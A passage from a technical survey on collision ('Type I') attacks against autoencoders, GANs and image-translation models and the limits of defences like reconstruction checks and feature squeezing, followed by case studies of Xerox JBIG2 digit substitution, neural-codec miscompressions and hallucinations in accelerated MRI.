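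Whether an attacker can find such an input depends on the model. Training pushes a VAE to preserve the strokes that distinguish digits, but if the model left one out anyway, the check would not detect the omission.

A sender could improve the check by measuring the error in small patches as well as over the whole picture, since the triangle inequality holds for each patch separately. If 26 pixels flip inside a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, the RMSD is 0.73 in that patch, compared with 0.182 over the whole digit. The sender would need separate thresholds for patches, because even a legitimate reconstruction has larger errors along the edges of strokes. Nobody appears to have tested this against a Type I attack.

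For faces, the sender could use a recogniser to check whether the input and the output show the same person. Sun and colleagues used FaceNet and InsightFace to compare two outputs, and the same programs could compare an input with its output. But recognisers also miss some features. Tang and colleagues altered 1,000 portraits to change the person's apparent gender while FaceNet still matched them to the same person. Thirty people judged the results, and on average 69.8% of the attempts succeeded. A recogniser is therefore useful alongside the pixel check, but would be a poor replacement for it.

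The check also assumes that the output should copy the input. For a denoising autoencoder, a threshold of 0.198 would reject digits with 39 flipped pixels, even though the model is meant to clean such images.

### Defenders without the input

A receiver who has only the latent code cannot measure the reconstruction error. Re-encoding the decoded picture doesn't help either if the attacker's input has the same code as the original.

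An honest sender can run the check and send the result along with the code. The receiver has to trust the sender, so this helps when a third party supplied the doctored file but not when the sender is the attacker. In a dispute over a signature, the signer may eventually have to produce the image. Anyone can then decode the signed file and compare the result with the image. The colliding pictures of Madden and colleagues would probably fail that comparison, because they looked like their sources but the files decoded to something else.

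### Feature squeezing

Many detectors for classifiers look for the noise that a Type II attack adds. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, simplifies the input and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It rejects an input x when the distance between f(x) and f(F(x)) exceeds a threshold, where f is the classifier and F is the simplifying step. The simplification is meant to destroy the attacker's carefully chosen noise but leave a normal image recognisable.

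Tang and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier. They reduced each pixel to black or white and smoothed the image by taking medians over 2-by-2 pixel blocks. They used 500 test digits, Type I versions of them, and Type II versions from four standard attacks. The figures are the percentages that the detector rejected at three thresholds.

| Images | Threshold 0.2510 | Threshold 0.6089 | Threshold 0.9353 |
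|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 23.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Type I examples | 30.6 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Type II examples, four attacks | 87.0 to 99.8 | 77.6 to 98.0 | 72.6 to 90.2 |

The detector caught most Type II examples but treated Type I examples almost like ordinary digits. Tang and colleagues write that there is no significant difference between Type I examples and ordinary digits, which is slightly too strong at the lowest threshold. For two independent samples of 500, a gap as large as the one between 23.4% and 30.6% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The difference is still far too small to be useful, since the detector would reject almost as many ordinary digits as Type I examples.

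The result was even clearer on FaceNet. With 5 by 5 pixel smoothing, the detector rejected 97.1% of Type II examples but only 3.2% of Type I examples and 6.4% of ordinary faces. With 3 by 3 pixel smoothing, it rejected 48.7% of Type II examples and none of the others.

The reason lies in how Tang and colleagues made their Type I examples. They searched through latent codes and decoded the result, so the images are clean digits and faces with no noise to remove. Sun and colleagues' attack on VAE images produces static, and squeezing would change static a great deal. Rounding uniformly random pixels to black or white alone moves the image by an RMSD of about 0.289. An operator could run the VAE on both versions and measure

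‖G(x′) − G(F(x′))‖.

If the match with the original depends on the exact pattern of the static, the second output will probably be a different picture. This is an inference that nobody appears to have checked. An attacker who knew about the test could build the static from black and white blocks that survive both steps, or include F in the search. Feature squeezing would also do little against the attack through the VAE's latent code, because that attack's inputs are decoded pictures much like those Tang and colleagues used.

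### When an autoencoder copies strange inputs

Engineers already use reconstruction error to find faulty products, fraudulent payments and unusual medical scans. The 2022 tutorial *An Introduction to Autoencoders* trains an autoencoder with a 64-number code on 60,000 handwritten digits, then hides a picture of a shoe among 10,000 new digits. The method relies on the model reproducing digits better than shoes, so according to the tutorial, it would fail if the autoencoder learned to copy every input.

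Research on anomaly detection has found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be low even for inputs that look nothing like the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for linear autoencoders in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. If a training point is moved along a direction that the model preserves, the model reproduces the movement perfectly, however far the point goes. The point can therefore end up arbitrarily far from every training example and still have zero reconstruction error, provided it had none at the start. For images, the distance is limited because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

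Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. Many use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more points where a unit switches on or off, in which case the network is linear from there on. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on two-dimensional data and found regions far outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the normal region. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off, did better at the edges but could still reproduce points between two clusters of data too well.

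For images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes, fed each picture back into the model and measured the reconstruction error. One picture resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reproduced training digit. In a second model, trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61. The paper defines these errors as mean squared errors of pixels between 0 and 1, but such an error cannot exceed 1, so the reported numbers must be something else. If they are sums over 784 pixels, the first model's errors correspond to RMSDs of 0.004 and 0.104.

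The problem did not appear in every run. It depended on the digits and the random starting weights. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained model for such regions before relying on it.

These failures matter less for Type I attacks than they seem to, because in each of them the model copies a strange input faithfully and the output is equally strange. A Type I attack needs an input that looks different from the original but produces a similar output. An input with a small reconstruction error lies close to its own output, so by the triangle inequality it must also lie close to the original's output if the two outputs are similar. Reconstruction error therefore directly measures whether the output shows what the input showed, even though it is an unreliable test of whether the input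 is normal.

### Teaching a model to reproduce strange inputs badly

Autoencoders often reproduce abnormal inputs well, so several methods try to make anomaly detection more reliable by raising the reconstruction error on those inputs. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), an ordinary autoencoder trained on MNIST reproduced an all-black picture, letters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to reproduce a shirt, which shows that it had not learned to copy every input.

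Their remedy, the normalised autoencoder, turns the reconstruction error into a probability. If l(x) is the error for input x, the model assigns x the probability density

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant called the temperature and Ω is the total of exp(−l(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input can then gain probability only if others lose it, so the model can no longer give a small error to everything.

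Nobody can compute Ω directly for images, but training depends only on how it changes with the model's parameters. Each training step lowers the error on real images and raises it on images drawn from the model's own distribution, which by definition are images the model reproduces well. If the model reproduces a strange picture well, that picture will eventually appear among the samples, and training will raise its error.

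The program draws the samples with Langevin Monte Carlo, which moves an image step by step towards higher probability while adding a little noise. An older method, contrastive divergence, starts at training images and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches images far from the data. Yoon and colleagues start from images the decoder can produce, because the model usually reproduces those well. They report that the resulting model detects outliers much better than an ordinary autoencoder.

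Such training could have a side effect against Type I attacks, because it pushes the model's output away from a strange input without specifying where the output should go. If the model learns to output a clean "1" for an all-black picture, the error rises as intended, but the black picture now collides with an ordinary "1" because both produce the same output. This better protects a sender who checks the error but leaves a receiver who doesn't check it worse off. The possibility follows from the training rule, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

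Other methods create such collisions deliberately. Bouman and Heskes describe how Astrid and others add noise to normal images and train the model to return the normal image. They also describe an autoencoder by Gong and others with a memory module, which limits the model's ability to reproduce abnormal inputs but also makes its reconstructions much worse in general. All of these methods use the mismatch between input and output to detect abnormal inputs. Defences that train the model against Type I attacks try to remove that mismatch, so an engineer has to decide which of the two protections to rely on.

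The normalised autoencoder could be more useful as an addition to the threshold check. An attacker who has to stay below the threshold needs inputs that are not real data but that the model reproduces fairly well, and the training raises the error on those inputs. It would not help if both inputs are ordinary digits, because the training keeps the error on real data low.

### Likelihood and typicality

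Another approach is to reject inputs that are improbable under a model of normal data, but this can fail. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Nalisnick and others in which VAEs assigned a misleadingly high likelihood to data unlike their training data. Bouman and Heskes cite the same work as showing that some of these inputs went completely undetected. In 2021, Yoon and colleagues wrote that the reasons were still unclear.

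Detection is difficult partly because the most probable point need not look like a typical sample. For a code of 512 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest when all 512 are zero, about 10¹¹¹ times higher than at a typical draw. Yet in practice no random draw comes close to that point. The squares of the 512 numbers add up to about 512, so the length of the code is almost always near √512 ≈ 22.6, and about 95% of draws have a length between 21.2 and 24.0. A test that accepts every code with a high enough density would therefore accept the all-zero code.

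A typicality test avoids this mistake. It rejects an input if its likelihood is unusually high or low, which for this code means checking that the length is in the usual range. But very different codes can have the same length, so a code with 22.6 in one position and zero everywhere else would pass.

A typicality test on a VAE's code can't detect a manipulated input whose code matches the original's. A test of the input's full likelihood would detect static, but only because static has a large reconstruction error, which the sender can measure directly.

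An altered input that matches the output but not the code can be easier to detect, though attackers often keep codes typical for reasons other than avoiding detection. Tang and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell encoded images from random draws from a normal distribution. They used it to keep their search among typical codes because the classifier guiding the search gives unreliable directions elsewhere. Sun and colleagues likewise limit how far the code can move in their second attack because the decoder works well only near familiar codes.

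Code tests should not be ruled out for VAEs. Sun, Zhu and colleagues reject them altogether in their survey because the encoder gives each input its own distribution of codes, leaving no single distribution to compare with. But training pulls all these distributions towards a standard normal, and an operator can also collect the codes of many real images and look for new codes that fall outside them. In Bouman and Heskes's first example, the strange picture came from a code at the edge of the map, where such a test might have worked. In their second, the code lay on the border between the codes for 0 and 1, where it would be harder to notice.

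An attacked image differs greatly from its original at the input but ends up similar at the output, so a defender may also be able to detect the attack in the network's early layers. The survey covers a related method that clusters the values of a hidden layer and looks for outliers. Ding and others tried it on generative models with a hidden backdoor, where a trigger in the input causes a malicious output. They could hardly separate inputs with the trigger from normal ones, and storing the values for 800 pairs of images took 40 gigabytes. They tested only backdoors and usually examined late layers, so it remains unknown whether early layers would reveal a Type I attack.

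### Tests on the codes of a GAN

The operator of a GAN service, who sees a code and the picture it produces, can't detect manipulation by measuring how far the code is from other codes, because ordinary codes are all far apart. If two codes each consist of 512 independent standard normal numbers, the difference in each position has a variance of 2. The squared distance is therefore about 2 × 512 = 1,024, so the distance is about 32 and usually between 30 and 34. An attacker who replaces a code with one 32 away has moved no farther than an honest user who draws a new code.

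The operator can still ask whether a submitted code looks like a random draw. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, showed how an attacker can pass this test. Their goal was different from a Type I attack: they wanted a GAN to produce pictures outside its subject, for example a handwritten digit from a generator of faces. Their program searched for a code z that minimises

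d(t, G(z)) + ρ(z),

where t is the picture the attacker wants, d measures the distance to it and ρ is a penalty for untypical codes. The penalty compares the average of the code's numbers, the average of their squares and further averages of higher powers with the values that a random draw should have. These averages are called moments. For normal codes the program matched the first four, and for uniformly distributed ones the first six.

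In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, the defender used the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether a set of numbers could come from a given distribution and is especially sensitive to extreme values. They attacked 30 combinations of generator type, training data, code length and code distribution. In 27 of them every manipulated code passed the test, and in the other three 99% did. The penalty used to disguise the codes increased the picture's error only slightly. For a generator trained on small photographs, with codes of 512 normally distributed numbers, the average squared error was 0.0037 with the penalty and 0.0027 without it.

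The pass rate is suspiciously high. The defender set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes, yet it rejected almost none of the manipulated ones. The chance that 128 genuine codes would all pass is about 1 in 700. An operator who receives many codes from one user could therefore notice that they fit too well, and could also reject any single code that fits implausibly well. An attacker could respond by aiming at slightly imperfect moments, drawn at random for each code.

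A more basic weakness is that this kind of test ignores the order of the numbers, so shuffling a genuine code gives exactly the same test result but usually a different picture. Matching four moments also places only four conditions on 512 numbers, which leaves 508 independent directions. The test restricts the attacker to ordinary-looking codes, but these can be more than far enough apart for a Type I attack. The generator determines whether any two of them produce nearly the same picture.

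Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a stronger defender could check the generated picture instead. This would catch a face generator producing a digit. In a Type I attack, however, the output is the same ordinary face that the original code produces, so an output check would not detect the attack.

In StyleGAN, testing the length of z would not help, because the mapping network rescales z anyway. Sun and colleagues altered the intermediate code w, possibly with a separate copy for each of the 18 layers. If so, an operator can use an exact test and reject any input in which the copies differ, since all 18 are identical in normal use. This would also block features that mix the styles of two faces by giving different layers different codes.

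### Going back from the output

A GAN has no encoder, but its operator could train one. Let E be a network that receives a generated picture and estimates its code. The operator generates the picture for a submitted code z′, runs E on it and compares the result with z′. Write c(z) for the distance between a code z and the estimate E(G(z)). The triangle inequality then gives

c(z′) ≥ ‖z′ − z‖ − c(z) − ‖E(G(z)) − E(G(z′))‖.

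Suppose E recovers the original code to within 5, and its estimates for the two nearly identical pictures differ by 2. An attacker's code 32 away from the original would then have an error of at least 25, which the operator can measure without knowing the original.

The check works only if E tends to return the honest code. If two ordinary codes produce the same picture, training does not favour either one. An encoder trained to minimise the squared error would return a point halfway between them, about 16 from each. Honest codes that share a picture with another ordinary code would then raise as many alarms as manipulated ones. The check therefore suits generators in which collisions mostly involve unusual codes. It appears to be untested as a defence.

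CycleGAN, an image translation design, already includes a network that can be used to detect manipulated inputs. It trains one network F to turn pictures of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, and a second network B to turn them back. The loss includes a cycle consistency term, which penalises the difference between an input x and its reconstruction B(F(x)). Together the two networks form an autoencoder whose code is the translated picture. An operator can run B on every output and reject any input that differs too much from its reconstruction.

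If two photographs x and x′ gave exactly the same map, B would return the same photograph for both, and it could not match both. Cycle consistency therefore discourages exact matches between maps. It discourages near matches much less, because B may respond strongly to differences that no person can see. If B magnifies differences a hundredfold, it could turn two maps that differ by a single one of 256 brightness levels into photographs 0.39 apart.

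Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler reported in 2017 that CycleGAN learns to do something of this kind. A map leaves out many details of the aerial photograph, such as the texture of roofs, yet the second network restored them from the map. The first network had learned to hide them there in a faint, almost invisible pattern, because the loss penalized missing details in the restored photograph and a realistic map has no visible place for them.

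An attacker could exploit such hidden signals. Two clearly different photographs can produce maps that look the same to a person, and each photograph can still pass the cycle check because the hidden pattern in its map identifies it. The encoder E for a GAN could have the same problem, since an attacker may change the picture by up to ξ and could use that change to hide the code z′ in it.

The operator can destroy most of the hidden pattern by blurring the map, adding noise or saving it at lower precision before running B. The check then measures what the visible map contains. But many unmanipulated photographs would also fail, because a correct map leaves out roof textures. Someone has to decide which details a translation should preserve and compare only those.

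### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker includes the detector in the search. If the detector computes a score s(x′) and rejects inputs with a score above τ, the attacker adds the term

μ·max(0, s(x′) − τ)

to the loss, where μ is a weight. The term is zero for inputs that pass and pushes all others towards acceptance. Pasquini and colleagues' penalty on moments works in much the same way, although it imitates genuine codes in general and not one particular test.

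MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017 to protect classifiers, is a cautionary example from research on small input changes. It used autoencoders first to reject images with a large reconstruction error and then to replace the accepted images with their reconstructions. The defense relied partly on attackers not knowing the exact autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner soon defeated it by training their own autoencoders and searching for small changes that deceived all of them at once. These changes also worked against MagNet.

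This defeat doesn't carry over directly to the reconstruction check against Type I attacks. A small change to a real image barely affects its reconstruction error, so a threshold on that error excludes few Type II examples. A Type I attack makes a large change that leaves the output the same, which must raise the error. An adaptive attacker can still choose originals that the model reproduces badly and alter them as much as the threshold permits.

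Tramèr proved a more general limit on detectors for small changes in 2022. Suppose a classifier with a detector handles every normal image correctly, and for every input within a distance ε of one it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. From this pair one can build a classifier that needs no detector and gives the right label to every input within ε/2 of a normal image:

1. Given an input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. There is at least one, the normal image itself.
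2. Whatever the search finds lies within ε/2 of the input and therefore within ε of the normal image.
3. The detector has accepted it, so its label must be right. Use that label for the input.

The search is impractical because it could take longer than the age of the universe, but it shows that a detector with such a guarantee is enough, in principle, to solve half of the robust classification problem. Researchers have found robust classification very hard, so claims of a nearly perfect detector deserve careful scrutiny.

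A similar argument applies to Type I attacks. A detector is perfect here if it never accepts two inputs that are more than ζ apart but have nearly the same output. Someone with only an output and unlimited computing time could list every accepted input that produces it. These inputs would all lie within ζ of one another, so any of them would be within ζ of the original image. A perfect detector can therefore exist only for a set of images whose outputs identify them almost completely.

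A short code cannot identify all images. For a continuous encoder with 20 outputs, the Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees that two patchwork images at least 0.217 apart have the same code, and a perfect detector with ζ below 0.217 would have to reject at least one of them. This does no harm in practice, because nobody sends grey patchworks. It does harm users when both images are ones an honest user might send, such as portraits of two people that a strongly compressing model turns into the same blurred face. Either portrait could be the original, so rejecting one would turn away an honest user.

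## Evidence from compression and imaging systems in use

Some systems already treat inputs with different meanings as the same, even when nobody is attacking them. Office scanners have stored the wrong digits, neural image codecs change details in photographs, and programs that speed up MRI scans can show structures the patient does not have. These accidents show which losses of information do harm and what drawbacks safeguards have, but not how often a Type I attack would succeed, because ordinary users don't search for inputs that cause errors.

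### The Xerox scanners

In July 2013, a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a clearly larger room next to it as only 14. The computer scientist David Kriesel, who made the fault public, describes the case in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. Text recognition was switched off, so the machine had changed the picture itself, yet the false numbers were sharp and neatly placed. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed because such columns are normally in ascending order. People found both errors only because the numbers were inconsistent with something else on the page.

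Kriesel then printed a page of digits in 7-point type and scanned it. Many of the 6s appeared as 8s in the scan, with the same small dent as the real 8s. The machine was evidently copying whole patches of the image from one place to another.

No neural network was involved. The scanners saved black-and-white pages in a format called JBIG2, which allows an encoder to save space by pattern matching:

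1. The encoder cuts the page into small segments, such as single characters.
2. It groups segments that look alike.
3. It stores one segment from each group, along with the positions where the group's members occur.
4. When someone opens the file, the decoder pastes the stored segment at every one of those positions.

If the encoder puts a 6 into a group represented by an 8, the reader sees a perfect 8. A page with 65 and a page with 85 in the same place can then produce the same output. A lossless version of the method also stores a difference image for each reused segment, from which the decoder can restore the 6. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this step out, so the fault lay in the encoder and not in the file format.

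The two colliding pages differ in very few pixels. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If a small 6 and a small 8 differ in 40 of them, the pages have an RMSD of about 0.002, far too small to count as a large change under Sun and colleagues' definition. A reconstruction check on the whole page would also miss the error. In a patch of 20 by 30 pixels around the digit, the same 40 pixels give an RMSD of about 0.26.

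The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors in the plan every time, so an attacker could have tried different layouts until a useful digit changed. The WorkCentre 7556 made different errors in each of three runs, which would have made the result hard to control.

When Kriesel reported the fault on 25 July, Xerox's support staff did not know it could happen. He published it about a week later. On 6 August, Rick Dastin, a vice president at Xerox, told him the company knew that its smallest-file setting could substitute characters. The manuals and an administration screen contained a warning, but the setting was called "normal". In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Dastin explained that Xerox had intended the setting for storing large numbers of low-quality images and for sending scans from places with little bandwidth.

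Dastin also assured customers that they would not see the problem at the factory settings, which used a higher quality level. Kriesel then reproduced it at that level, and on 11 August Dastin withdrew the assurance. A software bug allowed substitutions even at the highest quality level, though less often. By Kriesel's account the bug was eight years old, and reseller data suggested that hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use.

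In a Q&A, Xerox (2013) said that substitution was unlikely in normal office documents. It attributed the problem to "stress documents", which have small type or stray pixels, or have been scanned repeatedly. Kriesel replied that it also affected small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. Neither account includes an error rate.

Before a patch was ready, users could only raise the quality setting. *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* reports that one of Kriesel's readers found this made some characters unreadable. A user who sees an unreadable character can scan the page again, but has no reason to do so when a wrong digit looks sharp.

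The existing warning had not worked, since many customers used the "normal" setting without knowing the risk. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel saw only two reliable remedies. Xerox could remove lossy pattern matching, or it could watermark every file made with it to warn later readers and also make users dismiss a warning each time.

According to Kriesel's *Xerox patch pretested*, Xerox's patch switched off pattern matching in all compression modes, and he found no false digits on test pages where he had previously spotted them within seconds. Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) lists releases for different models from 22 August to 10 October. One customer still reported altered digits after installing the patch, but a Xerox manager wrote that tests on his machine had found none.

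Patched machines could no longer produce the smallest files, but Kriesel considered this unimportant because storage had become cheap. Xerox sold through many separate channels and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines received the patch. The patch also could not repair existing scans. If an encoder replaced a 6 with an 8 and kept no difference image, the original digit can be recovered only from the paper document or another copy.

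Germany went further than Xerox. *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (Johnson, 2015) reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) banned pattern matching in legally relevant scans by federal agencies from 16 March 2015. The ban includes soft pattern matching, which stores difference images. In a 2017 version of its guideline, BSI argues that even a correct implementation can't provide legal certainty, because nobody can reliably determine whether the scan matches the original.

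This is stricter than is mathematically necessary, because the decoded page is identical to what the scanner recorded if the encoder stores every difference. One possible justification is that a court sees only the finished file and cannot confirm from it that the encoder stored every difference.

BSI also forbids agencies to destroy the paper before a quality check. But for documents that need only normal protection, an agency with a high volume of scans may inspect just a sample, and an inspector looking for missing or illegible pages could easily pass a sharp but false digit. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, requires agencies to keep the originals of working scans for as long as they must keep the file. This preserves the evidence, but agencies have to store both the paper and the scans.

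### Learned image compression

Neural codecs can make similar errors in photographs. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) define a "miscompression" as a change of meaning between an image and its reconstruction after neural compression. Their test is whether a person would describe the relevant detail differently in the two images.

Hofer and Böhme compressed images from three standard test sets with five neural codecs and inspected the reconstructions of 552 images by eye. All five codecs produced miscompressions. They concentrated on two codecs whose results looked especially authentic: HiFiC, whose decoder is a GAN, and CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model. Both are trained to produce output that looks realistic as well as accurate. The more weight realism gets in training, the more freely the decoder can add details that were not in the original image.

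| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights go out; a cross disappears from a church tower; people vanish from a park |
| Geometry | Position, angle or outline | A person's profile changes; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | The form of an object | An 8 becomes a 6; green arrows on a traffic light become round lights |

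Hofer and Böhme add a separate mark for symbols, such as digits, traffic signs and religious jewellery, because a tiny change to a symbol can reverse its meaning. The Xerox case is consistent with this, since a reader can often correct a wrong letter from the rest of the word, but a wrong digit usually leaves a plausible number.

HiFiC changed the number 2264-7668 in one photograph to 2254-7664 when it compressed the file to about 1/26 of its original size. Both people and a text recognition program read the false number without difficulty. At the same file size, ordinary JPEG left the digits hard to read, but viewers could see the damage and knew not to trust them. CDC also tended to destroy text visibly, which makes a false reading less likely.

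A miscompression shows only that the output differs in meaning from the input. A collision also requires a second image that really contains the false number and gives nearly the same output. The false reconstruction is a good candidate if compressing it again with the same codec leaves it almost unchanged. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) offers some support from a different codec, JPEG AI, where each repeated compression changes the picture less. Hofer and Böhme did not test this on HiFiC or CDC.

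Hofer and Böhme looked for examples of miscompressions but did not measure how often they occur. They found that the errors appeared unpredictably, usually in small details, and that pictures of a single large object against a plain background were less prone to them. A forensic investigator, though, may need such a small detail. Hofer and Böhme note that a bystander's photograph helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and that the relevant part covered 0.2% of the picture.

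JPEG AI, an image standard based on neural networks, could bring the problem to ordinary photographs. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) presents 46,440 examples in which JPEG AI distorted textures, edges, colours or text and a traditional codec did not. Volunteers or paid raters recruited online confirmed the distortions. The total depends on how many images the researchers searched, so it is not an error rate, and a distorted texture does not necessarily change a picture's meaning. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* warns that such artifacts may change the content, and that examiners can easily confuse them with traces of AI-generated images and so might mistake a genuine photograph for a fake.

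*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) tested codecs at even smaller file sizes than they were designed for. Well before the file size reached zero, objects turned into implausible shapes, important things disappeared and the meaning of scenes changed abruptly. At zero bits, a decoder could in theory still produce a flawless photograph, but it would have no connection with the source. Every input would lead to the same range of outputs, as in posterior collapse.

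Hofer and Böhme propose automatic detectors that run during compression, while the sender still has the original, and assign more bits to regions where the meaning is at risk, so files would grow only as much as those regions need. For numbers, a program could compare the text it reads before and after compression. Comparing general image descriptions is less reliable. In their trial, ChatGPT mentioned the cross on a church tower only for the original image, but it described a watch the same way before and after its display had gone blank.

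They also suggest labels in the file's metadata, visible watermarks and icons. A label is easy to add, but viewers learn from it only that details may be false, not which ones. Someone can also remove it from the file. An examiner may still recognise JPEG AI from correlations between colour channels, which *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* found most useful at strong compression. Hofer and Böhme advise against neural compression for public surveillance and autonomous driving. They note with concern that a paper by developers of JPEG AI prominently lists both uses among the reasons for the standard.

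According to *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (2026), an important early use of JPEG AI could be to convert old JPEG files. A codec trained on undamaged images uses bits to encode JPEG's blocky patterns as part of the picture. A separate cleaning network can remove these patterns first, but this takes about 29 times as long as JPEG AI compression alone. The alternative is to train the codec itself to remove them.

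Engineers want a damaged picture and a clean one to give the same output. A faint real detail that resembles JPEG damage might also disappear, although this is an inference. An archive that deletes the old files after conversion could no longer check whether such details were lost. Keeping the files would preserve the evidence, as keeping paper originals does, but would give up the storage savings.

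### Medical image reconstruction

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the loss happens in the scanner, before any network is involved. To a good approximation, each measurement records how strongly the image contains a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction. A fast scan skips some of these patterns, and a program fills in the rest. If x is the image, A the table that describes the measurements and e the noise, the scanner records

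y = Ax + e.

Like a linear encoder, the scanner has a null space, which is the set of patterns that can be added to an image without changing the recorded data. For example, an image of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 unknown values. A scan that takes a quarter as many measurements leaves at least 49,152 independent directions undetermined in this simple model.

The program returns one of the images that fit the data, usually one that resembles its training images. Suppose a healthy patient and a patient with a small lesion would produce the same data, and their true images are a distance D apart. A program that returns one image for both must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. Retraining can change which patient gets the larger error, but it can't remove this minimum, because the scanner didn't measure the difference between them.

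*The troublesome kernel* (2020) shows what happens when two images a distance D apart produce nearly the same measurements. Suppose the measurements differ by at most η and a program reconstructs each image to within η. By the triangle inequality, its two outputs must differ by at least D − 2η. With D = 1 and η = 0.01, a change of 0.01 in the data changes the output by at least 0.98. Noise of that size could make a lesion appear in a healthy patient's image or disappear from a sick patient's. A program that is stable against such noise has to give both patients similar images, so it cannot be accurate for both. This strict conflict between resistance to small changes and resistance to large ones comes from the measurements, so it arises whatever program processes them.

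Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* to limit false details. They consider the set of all realistic images that could have produced the given data within the permitted noise. The patient's true image belongs to this set, and so does the program's output if it is realistic and fits the data. The error then can't exceed the greatest distance between any two images in the set. They also prove that small false details are unavoidable if a program is too stable, or if it fits the data and its outputs for the same data are too similar.

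They propose algorithms that estimate this distance without knowing the true image, and test them on MRI, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. The estimates approach the correct value if the sample of possible images is good enough, but could be too low if the sample lacks a rare kind of lesion. Other researchers generate several reconstructions from the same data and treat the places where the reconstructions differ as uncertain. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this can make a false detail look certain if the generated images do not reflect the true range of anatomy.

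Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning program for MRI, as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. In accelerated brain scans, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. The 84.8% figure covers every kind of new artifact, so the share with invented anatomy or false signs of disease could be much smaller. Images of two patients did have new marks in the temporal lobes that a doctor might have taken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

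A 2025 study, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, is more reassuring. Its raters had no significant preference between deep-learning and conventional scans on artifacts, and the researchers saw no clear case in which the faster method hid disease. They did find vertical bands only in the deep-learning scans. Such a study can still miss rare failures.

Some staff at the researchers' hospital nevertheless prefer to combine both methods, such as deep learning for one type of sequence and conventional scanning for another. The conventional sequence gives doctors a partly independent view of the same anatomy, as did the extra sequences that ruled out the false lesions, but it uses up some of the time that the faster method saves. Storing the raw measurements would take no extra scanner time and would let a hospital repeat the reconstruction with another program, but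 the measurements that the scan skipped would still be missing.
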